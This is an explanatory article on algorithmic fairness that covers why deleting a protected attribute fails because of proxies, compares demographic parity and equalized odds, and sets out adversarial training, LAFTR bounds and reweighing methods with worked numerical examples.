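# Removing a known protected attribute from machine-learning models: adversarial and supervised methods and their limits

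## What it means for a prediction not to depend on a protected attribute

Machine-learning models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical referral learn from records of past cases. Those records often include each person's sex, race, age or other protected attributes, on which the prediction should not depend. Some methods use these labels to weaken the dependence. They may train the model against a second model that predicts the attribute, edit the model's internal description of each person after training, reweight the training examples, or add a penalty for unequal results. The research goes back at least to 2008, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes how it grew from a niche topic into a major subfield with its own conference. Researchers in this field often speak of "removing" an attribute but mean quite different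 things by it.

### Records, representations and proxies

Each training record is a triple (X, A, Y). X is the input, which may be a row of census answers, a text or an image. A is the protected attribute, and Y is the task label, the outcome that the model should predict. A and Y are each 0 or 1 here. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) splits the model into an encoder and a classifier, a division that is useful generally. The encoder turns X into a vector of numbers Z, called the representation, and the classifier turns Z into a prediction. The classifier usually computes a score R, which is higher when Y = 1 is more likely, and then a decision Ŷ, which is 1 if R passes a threshold.

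Deleting the A column is not enough to stop a model from using A. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) shows this with a toy example. A coin flip sets A to 0 or 1, and a hidden quantity v follows a normal distribution with mean A and variance 1. Two measurements of v, u and w, each add independent noise of variance 1. The model is given A and u and must predict whether w is above zero.

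With both inputs, the most accurate rule predicts 1 whenever u + A is above zero, which gives positive predictions for 92% of the group with A = 1 and 50% of the other group. Without A, the best rule is a cut-off on u at about −0.39, which gives positive predictions for 84% and 61%, respectively. Deleting A only roughly halves the gap because u tends to be higher in the group with A = 1 and so still carries some information about A. A feature that correlates with A in this way is called a proxy.

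Real data are full of proxies. A single feature, such as a first name on a résumé, may be enough to predict A, but many weak ones also add up, as in a browsing history where no one site reveals much. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the joint strength of the proxies in several standard datasets by training a classifier to predict A from the remaining features. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Sex was predictable at 0.93 in the Adult census data and at 0.998 from chest X-rays. Race was less predictable in Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants, at 0.69.

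A model that never sees A can still reproduce a bias in one group's labels, but only if it can tell the groups apart, which strong proxies allow it to do. Ceccon and colleagues flipped every positive training label in the disadvantaged group to negative, trained a model on the non-protected features alone, and tested it on unaltered data. In Adult, the gap in true positive rate between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.55. In Compas, which has weaker proxies, the gap between the racial groups changed little, from 0.17 to 0.15.

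Free text has no protected-attribute column to delete. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names and changing nothing else. They removed the names and personal details and put gendered job titles into a neutral form. A simple word-based classifier still recovered the gender of the deleted name, with an AUROC of 0.90 for ChatGPT's résumés and 0.915 for Gemini's. One strong clue was *Fachkraft*, a formally neutral word for "specialist", which the language models used more often under female names. Predictions of ethnicity were close to chance. Leininger and colleagues add that recoverable gender is not itself evidence of discriminatory hiring, because an employer's system would still have to act on it.

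### Three definitions

If deleting A does not make a prediction independent of it, one has to state which kind of independence is wanted and test for it. Three definitions are most common, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave the second and third their usual form.

Demographic parity requires that the decision be independent of A:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

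In words, every group gets positive predictions at the same rate. The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap.

Equalized odds requires independence among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1, this equalises the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model marks as positive. For y = 0, it equalises the false positive rate, the share of actual negatives that the model marks as positive. The decision may still vary with A, but only because Y does.

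Equal opportunity keeps the condition for y = 1 and drops the one for y = 0. If Y = 1 means repaying a loan, people who would repay must have the same chance of getting one in both groups, but the chances of people who would default may differ between groups.

A model can fully satisfy one of these definitions and fall far short of another. The running example has two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first, 600 people have Y = 1, and in the second, 200 do, so the base rates (the share of each group whose label is positive) are 60% and 20%. Such differences are common. In the Adult data, where the model has to predict who earns above $50,000, 31% of men and 11% of women do. In the running example, a model that predicts Y perfectly has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds and therefore equal opportunity. But it gives positive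 predictions to 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, which is a demographic parity gap of 0.4. Any model that closes this gap must make some wrong predictions.

Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ, since they think a predictor that reports the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. They also object that demographic parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the percentages match. Both objections assume that Y can be trusted. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of models that predict reoffending, where the data record who is arrested, not who commits crimes, and police arrest some groups more readily than others. If the 60% and 20% in the running example were arrest rates, a perfect predictor of Y would reproduce the differences in policing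 and still satisfy equalized odds. The choice between demographic parity and equalized odds therefore depends partly on how far the labels can be trusted, and when base rates differ, a useful model generally cannot satisfy both. Neither definition guarantees much to an individual, because such criteria protect what Chouldechova and Roth call "average" members of a group, and a subgroup can be treated badly even when the group's average is satisfactory.

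### Leakage

The definitions above concern decisions. To test whether a representation Z still contains information about A, researchers train another classifier, which Elazar and Goldberg call an attacker. They finish training the main model, freeze it, compute Z for each record, and train the attacker to predict A from Z alone. If the attacker beats chance on records it has not seen, A has leaked. The same test works on scores and decisions.

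A protected attribute can leak into a model's representation even when it is uncorrelated with the label the model is trained to predict. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets, using equal numbers of positive and negative tweets from Black and white authors (with dialect as a proxy for race). An attacker recovered race from the representation with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they skewed the training data so that sentiment and race were correlated, the attacker's accuracy rose to 73.5%.

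That second test used balanced data for the attacker because differing base rates can themselves reveal the protected attribute. In the running example, an attacker that sees only the perfect predictor's decisions can guess "first group" for every positive and "second group" for every negative. It is right about 600 people in the first group and 800 in the second, or 70% of the total. Its advantage over chance comes entirely from the difference in base rates. On a sample with equal numbers of all four combinations of A and Y, the same attacker is right only 50% of the time. A leakage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the true labels alone reveal about A.

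*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how much more accurately gender can be guessed from a model's outputs than from the true labels. It used two collections of photographs, COCO, where the labels name objects, and imSitu, where they name actions. From the true labels alone, an attacker guessed the gender of the person pictured with 68% accuracy in both. From the outputs of models trained to predict those labels, attackers reached 70% in COCO and 77% in imSitu. Because the models make mistakes, the fair comparison is with true labels that contain as many random errors, from which attackers reached only 61% and 56%. Balancing the training images did not remove the difference. In a version of imSitu with as many men as women for every action, attackers did barely better than chance from the labels (54%) but still reached 75% from the model's outputs.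 Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled content contributes. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often beside women, a model may treat children as a sign of cooking. Some of the difference may also arise because the attackers on the models had real-valued scores, while the attackers on the labels had only yes-or-no entries.

A high attacker score proves leakage, but a low score is weaker evidence that there is none, because a better attacker might have succeeded. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds on leakage.

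### Decision, score or representation

The model computes the score R from the representation Z, and the decision Ŷ from R. So if Z is independent of the protected attribute A, R and Ŷ are too. But Ŷ can be independent of A even when R and Z are not. Suppose half of one group scores 0.9 and half 0.1, while half of the other scores 0.6 and half 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, both groups receive positive decisions at a rate of 50%, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. If the threshold rises to 0.7, the first group's rate stays at 50% and the second's falls to zero. Anyone who sees the scores can also identify each person's group without error, because no score occurs in both groups.

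Whether the decision, the score or the representation should meet the condition depends on who will use it. If a bank makes one kind of decision at one fixed threshold, parity in the decision may be enough. If several branches will set their own thresholds, the score has to meet the condition. Hardt and colleagues note that when a score satisfies equalized odds, so do the decisions made at any threshold. Independence in the representation Z is the most demanding condition, but it would in principle let the owner give Z to other parties, for tasks not yet chosen, without worrying about what they do with it.

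### Using the attribute in training and at prediction time

All these methods need A for the training records. Some also need it for each new person, which can prevent an organisation from using them. For example, a company might have records of its past employees' sex but be unable to ask applicants for theirs, or be forbidden to act on it.

The adjustment that Hardt and colleagues propose needs A both when it is fitted and at prediction time. It leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group, with some randomness where necessary, so that the error rates match. Adversarial training needs A as the adversary's target, but the main model doesn't have to take A as an input, though Zhang and colleagues remark that it usually does. In their toy example, the model trained for demographic parity gave A a negative weight and in effect predicted from u − A, which has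 the same distribution in both groups. By the same arithmetic as before, 76% of each group then get a positive prediction. Without A at prediction time, the model could not subtract it, and no cut-off on u would equalise the groups' positive rates except one that accepts everyone or no one.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines methods that use A only during training to equalise acceptance rates across groups. It simulates a firm that had hired purely on experience, where men averaged 11 years and women 5. The data also recorded hair length, which has no bearing on the job. A model trained to hire men and women at nearly equal rates, without access to sex when making decisions, began to favour long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom the unconstrained model would have hired, and it helped some long-haired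 men. The paper also proves that for any given pair of acceptance rates, group-specific thresholds on the best estimate of P(Y = 1 | X, A) are at least as accurate as any rule that uses only X. Where X determines A completely, a sufficiently flexible model can reconstruct A from X and apply the group thresholds anyway. Withholding A at prediction time may satisfy a legal rule about inputs, but it does not by itself make the treatment of individuals more even, and in the hiring example it made their treatment less even.

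### What a claim of removal has to specify

Anyone who claims to have removed the protected attribute A should be able to say what they removed it from (the decision, the score or the representation), which reader can no longer recover it, what the removal is conditional on, and which data it holds for.

The reader is whatever classifier will later try to extract A, by design or as a by-product of another task. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the dependence on the reader exact. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader is able to use. Write H_V(A | Z) for the smallest expected log loss (a penalty for putting low probability on the truth) that any predictor in V reaches when it guesses A from Z, and H_V(A) for the smallest without Z. The usable information is then

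I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information, which is zero only if Z and A are independent. For a smaller V, it can be zero even when A is fully present in Z, much as someone who cannot decrypt a message learns nothing from it. Processing Z further can raise it, as decrypting the message would. Chouldechova and Roth conclude that a downstream user with a more powerful model than the one used for the removal may be able to recover the attribute.

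Independence from A overall does not imply independence from A given Y, even on balanced data, where every combination of A and Y is equally common. On such data, a representation that reveals nothing about A guarantees demographic parity but not equalized odds, although Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it guarantees both. For example, let Z be 1 when A and Y differ and 0 when they agree. On balanced data, Z is independent of A. But among people with Y = 1, Z determines A, so a model that outputs Z has a true positive rate of 1 in one group and 0 in the other.

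Finally, whether a predictor has any of these properties depends on the population and on how A was recorded there, including any errors. The perfect predictor in the running example has a demographic parity gap of 0.4 in the population the two groups came from, but it satisfies demographic parity on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of A and Y.

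## Training against an adversary that predicts the attribute

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which is similar to the attacker used to measure leakage after training but is trained alongside the main model. The main model learns to predict Y, while the adversary learns to predict A from the main model's representation or output. The main model is updated to lower its own error and raise the adversary's. If the best possible adversary does no better than a constant guess, its input is independent of A. In practice nobody trains against the best possible adversary, which causes many of the method's weaknesses.

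### From domain adaptation to fairness

The technique comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014), which addressed a different problem, how to train an image classifier on labelled pictures of one kind and use it on unlabelled pictures of another. Ganin and Lempitsky added a second classifier that had to predict from the representation which kind a picture was, and they trained the encoder to make the two kinds look alike. In one experiment, the labelled pictures were 500,000 computer-generated images of numbers and the unlabelled ones were photographs of house numbers. The method raised accuracy on the photographs from 86.7% to 90.5%, compared with 92.4% for a model trained on labelled photographs. It failed when they tried to go from handwritten digits to house numbers.

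Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replace the two collections with two groups of people. They credit the idea of using an adversary to measure dependence to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. Their model has an encoder, a classifier, an adversary and a decoder, which reconstructs X from Z. The decoder matters if the owner wants to reuse Z for other tasks, because without it training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping information that doesn't help predict Y. With neither a classifier nor a decoder, the encoder could defeat every adversary by giving everyone the same Z.

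Edwards and Storkey compared this model with an earlier method that assigns people to clusters that reveal little about A. They tried 100 random settings of each method on five splits of the data. Adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity over most of the range, both on the Adult census data with sex as A and on hospital records with race as A.

Domain adaptation aims for accuracy on the new pictures, so it does no harm if the representation still reveals which collection a picture came from. But when A is a protected attribute, any trace of it left in Z is itself a failure.

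### One training step

Let θ be the encoder's weights, ψ the classifier's and φ the adversary's. L_Y is the classifier's loss (its average penalty for errors) when it predicts Y from Z, and L_A is the adversary's loss when it predicts A from Z. Training looks for

min over θ, ψ, max over φ: L_Y(θ, ψ) − λ L_A(θ, φ).

Because L_A has a minus sign in front of it, maximising over φ makes the adversary as accurate as possible, and minimising over θ makes it as inaccurate as possible. The weight λ sets how much task accuracy the encoder loses to make the adversary less accurate.

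Each training step takes a small batch of records, computes Z and both predictions, and then changes all three sets of weights by a small step of size μ:

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_Y/∂θ − λ ∂L_A/∂θ)

ψ ← ψ − μ ∂L_Y/∂ψ

φ ← φ − μ ∂L_A/∂φ

The classifier and the adversary each reduce their own loss, and only the encoder's update combines the two. Suppose an encoder weight amplifies a feature useful for predicting both Y and A. The derivative of L_Y with respect to this weight is −0.2 and the derivative of L_A is −0.5, so raising the weight would lower both losses. The bracket in the first line is then −0.2 + 0.5λ. When λ is below 0.4, the bracket is negative and the weight goes up, which helps both the classifier and the adversary, but when λ is above 0.4, the bracket is positive and the weight goes down.

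Standard neural-network software computes these derivatives by working backwards from the losses, then changes every weight to reduce the total loss. It has no built-in way to apply the minus sign in the encoder's update, so Ganin and Lempitsky added a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes Z forward unchanged, but on the backward pass it multiplies the derivative by −λ before sending it to the encoder. The adversary's own weights come after the layer, so they receive the ordinary derivative, and a single standard training step carries out all three updates.

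A later version of the method, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), multiplies the gradient by −1 in the layer and applies λ to the adversary's loss instead. The encoder's update stays the same, but the adversary's steps also scale with λ. Two implementations with the same λ can therefore train quite different adversaries.

At the start of training, the adversary has learned nothing and its derivatives are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ from 0 to 1 with the formula λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

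The encoder and the adversary also have to stay fairly evenly matched. With log loss, the signal that reaches the encoder through the adversary is proportional to the difference between the adversary's predicted probability and the true A. If the adversary gives the right group a probability of 0.99, the difference is only 0.01, so the encoder barely changes. An adversary that has learned nothing sends back a stronger but useless signal. Edwards and Storkey updated the adversary and the rest of the model on alternate batches, and found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy passed 90% and to pause the encoder when that accuracy fell below 60%.

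Gradient reversal is still in use. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) places a gradient reversal layer between an image encoder and a three-layer adversary that predicts gender, and sets the adversary's learning rate at five times the encoder's. For a text classifier, *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) repeats the training with different adversary weights, starting from zero, to measure how much performance the classifier loses with each reduction in demographic information.

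### An adversary that sees only the output

In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary does not receive Z. It receives the model's output, by which they mean the continuous score R, since a yes-or-no decision gives no useful derivative. For demographic parity, the adversary predicts A from R alone. For equalized odds, it receives R and the true label Y. For equal opportunity, it receives R but trains only on people with Y = 1. (Their formal definition of equalized odds, Definition 2, contains a misprint. It asks for Ŷ to be independent of A given Ŷ, which is true of every predictor. The condition should be on Y, as it is in the formula below the definition.)

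Giving the adversary the true label, Y, changes what the main model is penalised for. In the running example, with two groups of equal size and base rates of 60% and 20%, an adversary with no information has an expected log loss of 1 bit. The output of a perfect predictor lowers this loss to 0.88 bits, because most of the positives come from the first group. Training for demographic parity therefore penalises perfect prediction. In training for equalized odds, the adversary already has Y, so its loss starts at 0.88 bits. The perfect predictor is not penalised, because its output is the same as Y and cannot lower the loss any further.

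The main model's update differs from gradient reversal by one extra term. Let g_Y be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the main model's weights (the vector of its derivatives) and g_A the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The model takes a step in the direction opposite to

g_Y − proj(g_Y) − α g_A,

where proj(g_Y) is the part of g_Y that lies along g_A, or (g_Y · g_A / |g_A|²) g_A, and α plays the role of λ. The first term lowers the task loss and the last raises the adversary's. The middle term is there because the first can undo the work of the last. Suppose that g_Y = (3, 4), g_A = (2, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection, the sum is (2, 4). A step in the opposite direction lowers the first weight, and this reduces the adversary's loss. With the projection, which is (3, 0), the sum is (−1, 4). The first weight now rises and the adversary's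 loss rises with it, while the change in the second weight still lowers the task loss. For a small enough step this always holds: the model never helps the current adversary on the current batch. Plain gradient reversal offers no such assurance.

Zhang and colleagues use entropy to argue that R and A are independent if no adversary can use R to improve its prediction of A. The lowest expected log loss that any adversary can reach from R is the conditional entropy H(A | R), the uncertainty about A that remains once R is known. Without R, the lowest is H(A). Extra information never increases uncertainty on average, so H(A | R) is at most H(A), and the two are equal only if R and A are independent. If even the best adversary with access to R cannot get below H(A), then H(A | R) equals H(A), so R and A are independent and the model satisfies demographic parity. If the adversary also has Y, the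 same argument applies with H(A | Y) in place of H(A), and the conclusion is that R and A are independent given Y, which is equalized odds.

This argument assumes an optimal adversary. If a restricted adversary fails to predict the attribute, that rules out only the kinds of relationship it can fit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an adversary limited to linear regression, where failure shows only that no linear relationship is left. Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction with their concept of usable information.

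The argument also assumes that training defeats the adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does if both sets of weights converge and if L_A is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the main model's. (A convex function has no false minima where an optimiser could get stuck, and a concave one has no false maxima.) At convergence, neither side can gain by changing its weights. The adversary's loss is therefore no higher than if it ignored the output, and no lower than if the main model gave everyone the same output. These two limits are equal, so the output gives the adversary no advantage. Zhang and colleagues concede that most neural networks do not meet these conditions and that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory or practice. Newer methods have the same limitation. *FairITR* (2026), which assigns people to one of several treatments, proves that its decisions are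 independent of A only at the global optimum of the adversarial game.

In their toy example, this training achieves demographic parity almost exactly. A logistic regression that receives u and A learns roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7A), where σ turns any number into a probability. When they trained it against an adversary that predicts A from the output, it became σ(0.6u − 0.6A + 0.6), so the weight on group membership went from +0.7 to −0.6. The model now in effect predicts from u − A, which gives 76% of each group a positive prediction. The labels are positive for 76% of the group with A = 1 but only 50% of the other group, so the model reaches parity by giving at least 26% of the second group a wrong positive prediction.

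Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on real data, the Adult census records, with sex as A and equalized odds as the aim. The main model was again a logistic regression. The adversary was also small, but it could sharpen the score into an approximate yes-or-no decision and weigh it differently for each value of Y. Their first attempts got stuck at models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Increasing α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the main model's step size helped. The error rates on the test set were as follows.

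| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The gap in false positive rates fell from 6.7 to 0.5 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 8.3 to 1.1. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The model still gave positive predictions to 22% of men and 12% of women, which is expected when base rates differ and the aim is equalized odds.

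High-earning women gained almost nothing from this. The model identified 327 of the 590 in the test set, compared with 325 before. The false negative gap closed because the model missed 222 more high-earning men, and the false positive gap closed largely because it wrongly marked 193 more women as high earners. Equalized odds does not distinguish between this result and a model that gets better at recognising high-earning women.

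### An adversary that sees the representation

An adversary that reads only the output protects only that output, so Z may still contain A, and anyone who trains a new classifier on Z can use it. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) consider a data owner who sells representations to other firms without knowing how they will use them. Some buyers may be indifferent to fairness, and some may want to discriminate. Their method, LAFTR, keeps the four-part model of Edwards and Storkey, in which the adversary reads Z, but gives the adversary a new objective. From this objective they derive a guarantee that covers every classifier a buyer could train on Z.

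Write h(Z) for the adversary's guess at A, either 0 or 1. For demographic parity, the adversary maximises

L(h) = P(h = 1 | A = 1) − P(h = 1 | A = 0).

The adversary's objective is 1 if the adversary is always right and 0 if it ignores Z. The claim is that the optimal adversary, h*, reaches a value at least as large as the demographic parity gap of any classifier g that maps Z to 0 or 1.

The proof turns the classifier into an adversary. Suppose first that g gives positive predictions more often to the group with A = 1. An adversary that simply copies g has the objective

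L(g) = P(g = 1 | A = 1) − P(g = 1 | A = 0),

which is exactly g's demographic parity gap. If g favours the other group, the adversary guesses the opposite of g. Its objective is then

L(1 − g) = P(g = 1 | A = 0) − P(g = 1 | A = 1),

which is again the gap. The optimal adversary does at least as well as either of these, so L(h*) is at least as large as the gap. Since g could be any classifier, the bound holds for all of them, including one built to discriminate. Edwards and Storkey had already given a version of this bound for demographic parity.

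The bound has a simple reading in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the adversary's accuracy in the two groups:

L(h) = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

If the best adversary is right 56% of the time, no classifier trained on Z can have a demographic parity gap above 0.12. In the running example, the attacker that saw a perfect predictor's decisions was right 70% of the time. This gives a bound of 0.4, which equals that predictor's demographic parity gap.

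If a trained adversary scores 56%, a gap of at least 0.12 is possible, because the adversary could itself serve as the classifier. A larger gap may also be possible, since a better adversary might exist. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, find the same weakness when they bound the mutual information between Z and A. Their bound holds only after they add a term for the adversary's distance from the optimum, and that term depends on a distribution they cannot compute.

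For equalized odds, LAFTR's adversary also receives Y, and its objective is L computed among people with Y = 0 plus L computed among people with Y = 1. The bound then covers the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates, because the adversary can output g's prediction for one value of Y and the opposite prediction for the other. For equal opportunity, the objective keeps only one of these terms.

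The adversary constructed in the proof uses nothing from Z beyond g's output. Madras and colleagues point out that an optimal adversary with access only to the decisions, and to Y where necessary, has an objective equal to the gap. Training against it amounts to adding the gap to the loss as a penalty, which can be done without an adversary. The effect of an adversary that reads Z extends well beyond the current classifier, and in their experiments this advantage appeared when they reused Z for new prediction tasks.

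### Which gap closes

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ, so the choice of objective should matter in practice. Song and colleagues trained LAFTR on the Adult dataset with each of its three objectives and measured all three gaps each time.

| LAFTR trained for | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
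| Equalized odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

Each version has the smallest gap on the criterion it was trained for. The version trained for demographic parity has by far the largest equalized odds gap, more than three times that of the version trained for equalized odds. Training for equalized odds leaves the largest demographic parity gap. The equal opportunity gap varies much less. Madras and colleagues define it on people with Y = 0, so it compares false positive rates, and most of the 0.244 equalized odds gap in the first row must come from false negatives. In Adult, far more men than women have high incomes, so a model that equalises the rate of positive predictions has to classify many high-earning men as low earners or many low-earning women as high earners.

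Madras and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their tests on the Adult dataset. When they pushed the fairness gaps close to zero, the objective designed for a particular fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy for a given gap on that criterion. At larger gaps the results were uneven, which they attributed to the instability of adversarial training.

Song and colleagues also object that the adversary's weight has no interpretable relation to the size of the gap, so anyone who wants a gap below some limit has to train many models and check which ones meet it. Their method lets the user set limits on the information about A in Z, and raises the relevant weight during training for as long as Z exceeds a limit. When they set limits for all three criteria at once, the representation had gaps of 0.057, 0.123 and 0.026. Each was the second smallest, after the LAFTR version trained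 for that criterion. The comparison is not exact because the final classifiers differed.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* that which gap closes depends on the adversary's training data as well as the objective. An adversary trained on everyone can use differences in base rates to predict the attribute, so it pushes the main model towards demographic parity. If it trains only on people with the same outcome, it cannot use those differences and pushes the model towards equal opportunity instead, even with the same encoder, loss and λ.

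Beutel and colleagues also found that an adversary works much better with equal numbers from each group than with a random sample. An example from Madras and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose that Z is a single bit and that 5% of people have A = 1. Z is 1 for 40% of this group and for 3% of everyone else. An adversary that minimises log loss on a random sample gives A = 1 a probability of about 3% when Z is 0 and about 40% when Z is 1. Both are below one half, so it always predicts A = 0, and L(h) is zero. Yet a classifier that outputs Z has a demographic parity gap of 0.37. LAFTR's objective avoids the problem by averaging the adversary's loss within each group first, which has much the same effect as balancing the sample. The example somewhat overstates the case against log loss, because the adversary's probabilities still depend on Z. Its loss is about 16% lower than it would be without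 Z, so training would still push the encoder to change.

More encouragingly, they found that the adversary can be trained on very little data. Only the adversary's training requires values of A, so an organisation that has recorded the attribute for a small share of its records can train the main model on all of them and the adversary on that share.

### Instability and the price in accuracy

Ordinary training minimises a fixed loss function, but in adversarial training each side's update changes the loss function for the other, and training may never converge. This can happen even in a simple game where one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% with every step, and they circle outwards indefinitely.

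Edwards and Storkey complained of an "unstable dynamic" between the model and its adversary. Zhang and colleagues call the method "touchy" and report that it diverges quickly with the wrong settings. Using a fixed penalty instead removes the need to train an adversary. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a penalty that compares the two groups' predictions directly, and reports a more stable trade-off between accuracy and fairness across settings than earlier penalties gave.

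Several methods try to keep the encoder and the adversary balanced during training. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) dampens the interaction between the two and builds the encoder up in stages. It reports better removal and better reconstruction than the existing approach, but warns that a strong opponent may still find information that a weak adversary missed. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) adjusts λ as training proceeds. Another common method is to update the adversary several times for each update of the encoder. Song and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 adversary updates and found that the number made little difference to the final representation in their set-up.

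Adversarial training would usually reduce accuracy even if it were perfectly stable. If A and Y are correlated, anything in Z that helps to predict Y also tends to help predict A, so enforcing independence from A removes some of the information useful for predicting Y. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, but enforcing it usually makes imperfect models less accurate. The model trained on Adult lost 1.5 percentage points.

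*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off on images. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture on a long list of readable concepts, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", and then predicts the label from these scores with a single layer of weights. In principle, this should hide details of a person's appearance that are irrelevant to the task. The model had to recognise 200 actions in about 20,800 pictures from imSitu, with gender as A. Tong and colleagues trained an adversary to predict gender from the model's output. Following Wang and colleagues, they measured bias amplification by comparing leakage from the model's predictions with leakage from true labels with errors added to match the model's error rate.

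| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Bias amplification, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 44.1%, 42.8% | 8.7%, 7.2% |
| Concept model with sparse weights | 41.5%, 40.1% | 8.2%, 6.9% |
| Concept model using only the strongest concepts | 43.4%, 42.7% | 7.8%, 6.3% |

The paper's text reports accuracy losses of 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, although its numbers for the sparse model give a loss of nearly 1.5. Bias amplification fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points.

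Deleting the most gendered concepts worked less well. When Tong and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, bias amplification did not improve, and they suspect that the model had picked up gender from the remaining concepts. Switching the concepts off after training reduced amplification by only 0.3 to 0.5 points and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. The adversary has an advantage because it responds to any combination of concepts that reveals gender, even when no single concept looks gendered.

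Still, the adversary removed only between a sixth and a fifth of the amplification in each model. The small loss in performance may partly reflect how much amplification remained. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) find that most well-known methods do not accurately remove demographic information from representations, and they suspect that the benefits reported in earlier studies depended on this failure.

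## Reweighting, penalties and separate classifiers for each group

In adversarial training, the encoder learns about A only through a second classifier, which may be too weak and can make training unstable. Simpler methods use A directly to weight the training records, penalise differences between the groups or set the decision rule. Most of them are easier to train, but few are designed to remove A from the representation.

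### Reweighing the training records

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from training data in which A and Y are correlated. They give each record a weight that removes the correlation:

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y).

The numerator is the share of records that would have A = a and Y = y if the two were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. Combinations rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1. In the running example, half the people are in each group and 40% of all labels are positive, so the first group's positives get a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3, or about 0.67.

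| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, Y = 1 | 600 | 0.67 | 400 |
| First group, Y = 0 | 400 | 1.5 | 600 |
| Second group, Y = 1 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Second group, Y = 0 | 800 | 0.75 | 600 |

After weighting, 40% of each group is positive. Any learning method that accepts weights can train on these data. For methods that don't, Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample in the weighted proportions. The model doesn't need A to make predictions.

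They also tried changing the labels, which they call massaging. The number of labels to change in each group is the gap in base rates times the product of the two group sizes, divided by the total number of records. In the running example this is 0.4 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000, or 200. The method turns 200 of the first group's positives into negatives and 200 of the second group's negatives into positives, starting with those that a preliminary classifier scores as most borderline. A related method, preferential sampling, keeps the labels but duplicates or drops borderline records.

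On the Adult census data, a decision tree had a demographic parity gap of 16.5 percentage points, and deleting sex from the data did not change the gap. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing gave a somewhat worse trade-off than massaging and preferential sampling.

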